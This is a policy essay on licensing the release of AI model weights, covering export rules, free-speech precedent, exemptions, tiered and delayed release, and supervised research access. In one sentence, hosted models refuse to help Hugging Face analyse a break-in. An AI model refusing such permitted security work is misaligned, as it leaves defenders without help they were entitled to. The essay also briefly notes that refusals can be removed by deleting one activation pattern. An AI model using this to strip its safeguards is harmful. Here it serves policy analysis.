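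The US government tried to license exports of model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the export control list. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and some allied countries.

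The rule exempted open weights because officials judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. Each stronger open release could therefore have freed some closed models from control.

Because published weights were exempt, a company would have needed a licence to copy its weights to a data centre in a country without an exception, but not to publish the same weights to the whole world. The exemption makes sense if officials expected open models to stay behind the frontier, where they were at the time. If a developer had published a model at the frontier, the government would have had to choose between its controls and the exemption.

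Nobody found out which it would choose. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The episode provides no evidence of how licensing affects releases, but it shows that officials writing a licence requirement for frontier weights on national security grounds saw a way to exempt open models.

The publication exclusion is also only a regulation, and the government has narrowed it before. Since 2020, some files for making guns with 3D printers have remained under export control even when people post them online. The Commerce Department could try to do the same for model weights above some threshold, but it would then have to defend the decision under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

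### Whether publishing weights is speech

The free-speech argument against licensing comes from a dispute about encryption. In the early 1990s, American export law treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

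In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that source code is speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech because they stop speech before anyone can hear it.

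A prior restraint can still be lawful if it has the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in a 1965 film censorship case. Officials must decide within a short, fixed period, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must justify the restriction. The encryption rules had no firm deadline and gave applicants no way to challenge a refusal in court.

The decision has limited value as a precedent. The court withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. From 2000, people could publish most encryption source code after notifying the government, which turned the licence requirement into something like a disclosure rule. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful.

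Encryption licensing also gives some idea of how government control of software publication affects open development, which in that case moved abroad and continued. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Canada, had programmers outside the United States write its encryption so that it could distribute the result freely. An important open-source encryption library came from Australia. Frontier AI would be harder to move, because training a frontier model takes thousands of export-controlled chips, whereas encryption can be written on a laptop.

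*Bernstein* is hard to apply to weights. The judges limited their decision to source code, which people write and read, whereas nobody writes weights and people can learn little from reading them. Weights resemble compiled code, which the decision did not address. A government lawyer would argue that publishing weights hands over a working machine, which the First Amendment does not stop the government from regulating.

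Those who think weights are speech can reply that researchers publish them to communicate a scientific result, which other researchers can check only if they have the file. Interpretability researchers do study the weights themselves, using software. Weights also let a model produce text, but that alone doesn't make the file somebody's speech.

A licence might survive even if courts found that weights are speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against publishing a program for copying DVDs. Nobel and colleagues mention the case among the few earlier attempts to ban particular kinds of code. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed, and so had to meet a less demanding standard. A licence that depended on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have a similar defence. Courts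 have also shown some willingness to hold back dangerous technical information. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case when others published similar material.

The constitutionality of a licensing law would depend heavily on how it is drafted. Anthropic's leaked bill would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a release, which comes close to the safeguards in the film case. A law that let an overworked office leave applications unanswered for months would repeat the faults of the encryption rules. Disclosure rules raise a different constitutional question, about when the government can make a company speak, but they don't stop anyone from publishing a model.

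The argument also supports a right to publish weights better than it supports a right to train models. A court might decide that weights are speech once they exist and still let the government license the training run that produces them, much as a city can require a building permit for a newspaper's printing plant. An open-weight developer refused permission to train would then have no weights to publish, even with a right to publish them.

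## Exemptions proposed for open and academic developers

Both supporters and critics of licensing have proposed ways to spare open and academic developers. The proposals range from exempting every open release to letting approved researchers study a model whose weights stay private.

### Three test cases

Suppose a law requires a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and three American developers want to publish weights.

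- **A university group** has trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.
- **A non-profit** has trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Real open models come this close. The start-up Thinking Machines published one called Inkling in July 2026, and the figures that Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, gives for it (41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens) work out at the same amount.
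- **A large company** has used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its model is about as capable as the best closed ones, including at breaking into computers.

| Exemption | University | Non-profit | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | May publish | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| All open releases | May publish | May publish | May publish |
| Accredited research institutions | May publish | Needs a licence unless it counts as one | Needs a licence |
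| Non-commercial or small developers | May publish | May publish | Needs a licence |
| Tiered release | May publish, perhaps after light tests | May publish if tests find little danger | Depends on the tests and the scheme |
| Delayed release | May publish at once | May publish at once | Has to wait |
| Supervised access only | Not affected | Could be required to host its model | Approved researchers study the model; weights stay private |

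The university needs no exemption, because a sensible threshold already excludes it and hardly anyone wants to license it. Even Toh and Jain, who oppose open weights at the frontier, want models for teaching to be as open as possible. The non-profit's problem is mostly money, and cheaper tests or a slightly higher threshold could solve it. The large company's case is different because people disagree about whether anyone should publish such a model at all.

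### Exempting every open release

The simplest design is a law that covers only closed models, an approach the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 also takes. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The exemption may not last, as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

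A full exemption removes the complaints about both control and cost, but it is easy to exploit. A company that expected officials to refuse a licence for its closed model could publish the weights instead. The law would then have pushed the company towards a release that officials cannot stop. A company could also publish a model that few people can run, while making its money from the hosted version. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes the broader point that publishing a model does not give people the computers and skills to use it.

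The main objection is that a full exemption would leave open models unregulated, even though a check before release matters most for them because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Özcan and colleagues warn of a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones face very little. They point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for help with weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. As they concede, general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison is better evidence of uneven scrutiny than of equal danger.

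Defenders of open models reply that refusing a release also does damage, because it removes outside scrutiny and competition. Nvidia and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a good example of the benefits of scrutiny. By studying open weights, researchers learned that they could switch off a model's refusals by removing one pattern from its internal activity, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Closed developers train their models in similar ways, so the findings matter to them too. But researchers made these discoveries on models well behind the frontier of their day, which supports having good open models more than exempting the most capable ones. The argument from competition applies more directly to the large company,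 since customers who need the best model have few suppliers.

Another reply is that withholding a model may delay the wrong people. Commey points out that it delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights or use another country's model, while a small hospital has to wait. But an amateur attacker usually has no alternative either, and gains nearly the full benefit of an open release. Commey also warns against trusting developers' own preferences, because closed access protects a company's subscription income, and open release can undercut a competitor while leaving strangers to be harmed by misuse.

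Few prominent advocates of open models ask for a full exemption, and the July letter does not. Reflection AI argued for exemptions based on capabilities at a meeting on the government's framework, according to a report quoted by Lambert (2026) in *6 months to live for open models*. That would protect weaker open models but not necessarily the large company's. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers strongly opposes licensing but proposes, if necessary, requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testers and document their reasons for publishing. That is most of what a licence applicant would have to do. The remaining disagreement is over who decides on release once the results are in, which would be the developer under the commentary's proposal and officials under a licence.

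### Exempting institutions and small developers

An exemption for accredited research institutions would let universities train and study models of any size. New York's legislature and the European Union have each written a version. The exemption would not help the university in the example, which is already below the threshold, but it would help a future consortium with enough public money to exceed it.

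An exemption for universities is easy to defend if they don't release their models' weights. If it also covered publication, a large company could avoid licensing by paying a university to train and publish its model. Legislators could exclude projects with commercial sponsors, but many academic laboratories depend on such sponsors for their computing. The exemption would also leave out non-profits that aren't universities. A law could list approved research organisations, but an official would have to decide which ones qualify, and companies could found research institutes of their own.

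Exempting non-commercial or small developers would directly protect non-profits. Amodei has supported exemptions based on revenue and spending, while Bommasani and colleagues advised against relying on company size. A large company could abuse such an exemption by giving its weights to a friendly foundation, which would publish them for free while the company earned money from hosting or chips. Counting the revenue of everyone who paid for the training would make this harder. The exemption would still face the safety objection that a non-profit's model can be as dangerous as a company's.

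Zhipu's terms for GLM-5.3, published in August 2026, include a size threshold. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), companies must pass a security review only if they have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service. This puts the burden on companies that can afford it, but it does not affect an attacker who runs a private copy. Such terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

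A regulator could reduce the cost of testing for the non-profit instead of exempting it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that when two evaluations are equally effective, regulators should require the less burdensome one. To make that possible, researchers would have to record how much each evaluation costs and how intrusive it is, as well as how well it works. A regulator could then begin with cheap automated tests and ask for expensive experiments only if the results were worrying. The burden would rise less sharply at the threshold, and the model would still be tested.

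Inkling gives an idea of what fuller testing involves for a model the size of the non-profit's. Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give. A start-up with rich investors can pay for this, but a non-profit might need government testers to do part of it. Disclosure is a separate burden. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

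### Release that depends on test results

Under tiered release, how open a model may be depends on its capabilities, regardless of the developer's size or status. The proposals differ on who should judge those capabilities and what evidence is enough.

Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to set the danger thresholds and publish the testing methods. Specialists in fields such as biology would help define the threats, and security agencies could contribute classified information. The template they cite for the evidence is the "safety case" used by Britain's AI Security Institute, which uses explicit arguments to tie precise claims about a system to evidence. For example, a developer might claim that an attacker with $1 million could not retrain its model to help make a pathogen, then supply the results of its own attempts at such retraining.

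Most models would stay open under the scheme proposed by Özcan and colleagues. If a model exceeded the thresholds but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download the weights, and others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give users the weights. Özcan and colleagues admit that some models may become too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They give no figures for the thresholds. They also note that national institutes have very different priorities, so a company might look for the most lenient one unless governments agreed on common standards.

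Toh and Jain would have an independent body certify each system's tier, using the highest of their four scores:

Tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

Autonomy scores run from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. A score of 3 or 4 pushes a system towards the top tier even if its capabilities alone would not. To judge safety, the body would examine tests for dangerous capabilities, whether the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, records of use and any history of incidents. If evidence is missing, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the evidence is available.

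However, good evidence can only widen access within a tier, and the top tier does not allow public weights. The large company therefore could not get permission for an open release from Toh and Jain's body even if its safeguards survived every attack, although it could under the scheme from Özcan and colleagues.

Toh and Jain's rules could also cause problems for the university. A system offered for research belongs at least in the middle tier, however weak it is, and that tier requires that users be identified and their use recorded. Nobody can record the use of downloaded weights. Toh and Jain say that weaker systems in the tier may have open weights, so they presumably don't intend to prevent their release, but a law copied from their table could restrict a harmless academic model that would fall below a compute threshold. The university could avoid the problem by declaring its model a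 teaching tool, but the certifying body would audit such declarations, which means more work for both.

The developers' own schemes leave release decisions to the developer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can fully release a green model, but releases a yellow one in stages or to vetted users and holds back a red one. A model counts as green only if its risk remains acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning.

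| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Could frontier weights become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Safety institutes set the standards | Tests against specific threats; safety case | Yes, but perhaps not for some models |
| Toh and Jain | Independent certifying body | Highest of four scores | No |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Developer | Acceptable risk even after hostile fine-tuning | Yes |
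| Thinking Machines | Developer | Tests, and how well prepared defenders are | Yes |

Thinking Machines concedes that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. It approved Inkling largely because people could already download models that were at least as capable in dangerous fields. That reasoning would not help the large company much, because a company about to publish the most capable open model in the world cannot make the same argument.

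Tiers also shift the burden of proof. The commentary in AI Frontiers proposes allowing open release by default and restricting it only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only on credible evidence that the model's risks are under control. When tests are inconclusive, as they often are for very capable models, a large company could release its model openly only under the commentary's rule.

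### Waiting for closed models

A regulator could let the large company publish its weights once a stronger closed model had been available for, say, six months. That would give defenders time to fix flaws with the closed model's help. The university and the non-profit would not have to wait, because closed models much stronger than theirs have already been available that long.

Open models already come out several months after closed ones, without any rule requiring a delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that this gap would help if closed AI systems were aligned (reliably acting as people intend) and open ones were dangerous, because the closed systems would have about six months to warn people and prepare. On that view, a compulsory delay would matter only when an open model had nearly caught up, as the large company's has.

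How much a delay helps depends on how defenders use it. Commey considers a scheme in which selected defenders get a model early, and calculates the chance that a defender has protection working before a capable attacker finds a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protections in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. Commey's illustrative rates are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year, so a defender needs about five months on average and an attacker about a year. At these rates, a two-week delay has a 9% chance of success and a six-month delay has a 60% chance. Even an endless delay has only a 72% chance, because some attackers find a substitute before defenders put protections in place. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months,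 a one-year delay succeeds 11% of the time.

Nobody has measured these rates. Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with ordinary safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, and permanent control in 18%. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, permanent control rose to 32% and almost tied with publication. These percentages mainly show how much the answer depends on guesses about attackers and defenders, and they are not probabilities.

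So far developers have chosen their own delays. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days in 2019, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two more weeks because the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. The delay did not remove the ability that had caused the concern, and in October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cybersecurity.

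GLM-5.3 also illustrates how hard it would be to decide when a waiting period begins. By Zhipu's own figures, it scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 83.8, but it was behind Fable 5 at exploiting them. If the regulator compared the models on finding flaws, Fable 5 would not count as stronger, and its launch would not have started the waiting period. If the regulator compared them on exploiting flaws, a six-month wait would have started at Fable 5's launch and ended on 9 December.

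A rule like this would also give closed developers some control over their open competitors. If a closed company kept its best model for internal use, that model would not start the waiting period, and an open developer that had the strongest model would have no stronger one to wait for. A large open developer could at least sell a hosted version while it waited. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes any enforced delay, because users who need the best models would always have to rent them from a few companies.

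### Research on weights that stay private

If the large company is not allowed to publish its weights, outsiders can still study the model under supervision. Thinking Machines describes several levels of access. Defenders might first use the model through a hosted service and later fine-tune it on the company's servers. Vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. The company can monitor all of this and revoke access.

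| Research task | Supervised access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | If the host allows it | Yes |
| Examine and change its internal activity | If the host provides the tools | Yes |
| Repeat an experiment years later | If the host keeps the same version | Yes |
| Use confidential data | If the host may see the data | Yes |
| Publish an altered model | Usually not | Yes, within the developer's terms |
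| Work without a large computer | Yes | Only on rented machines |

Supervised access can be better for a poorly funded laboratory, which could never run a model like Kimi K3 itself, but somebody else decides what research is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues suggest copying dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access under security rules. But an AI company that approved its own applicants would be choosing who may look for faults in its product. An independent committee would be fairer if it published its criteria. The White House framework sets a poor example. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government is not publishing the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful models, and that smaller laboratories are unhappy about it.

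Giving approved researchers their own copies of the weights would let them do nearly everything that publication would, but any copy could leak. If 200 institutions held the weights and each had an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 87%. Keeping the model in a sandbox avoids this risk, but the host would control which tools researchers could use.

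Security teams may need access to a model within hours, so a committee that meets monthly would be too slow for them. When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse its break-in, the company used an open one instead. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted but unpublished model on their own computers, or that hosts could offer identified responders an emergency mode, with tamper-evident logs and a review afterwards.

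Researchers without an affiliation would lose the most. dbGaP generally requires an applicant's institution to sign the request and take responsibility for how the data is used, so a similar scheme for AI would exclude people who work alone. EleutherAI, which helped produce the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering dangerous knowledge, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. Such a group can start work on published weights the same day, but under supervised access it would first have to find a university to sponsor it or a host willing to accept individuals who prove their identity. Neither would help researchers disqualified by their nationality, as Anthropic's foreign employees were under the June 2026 order.
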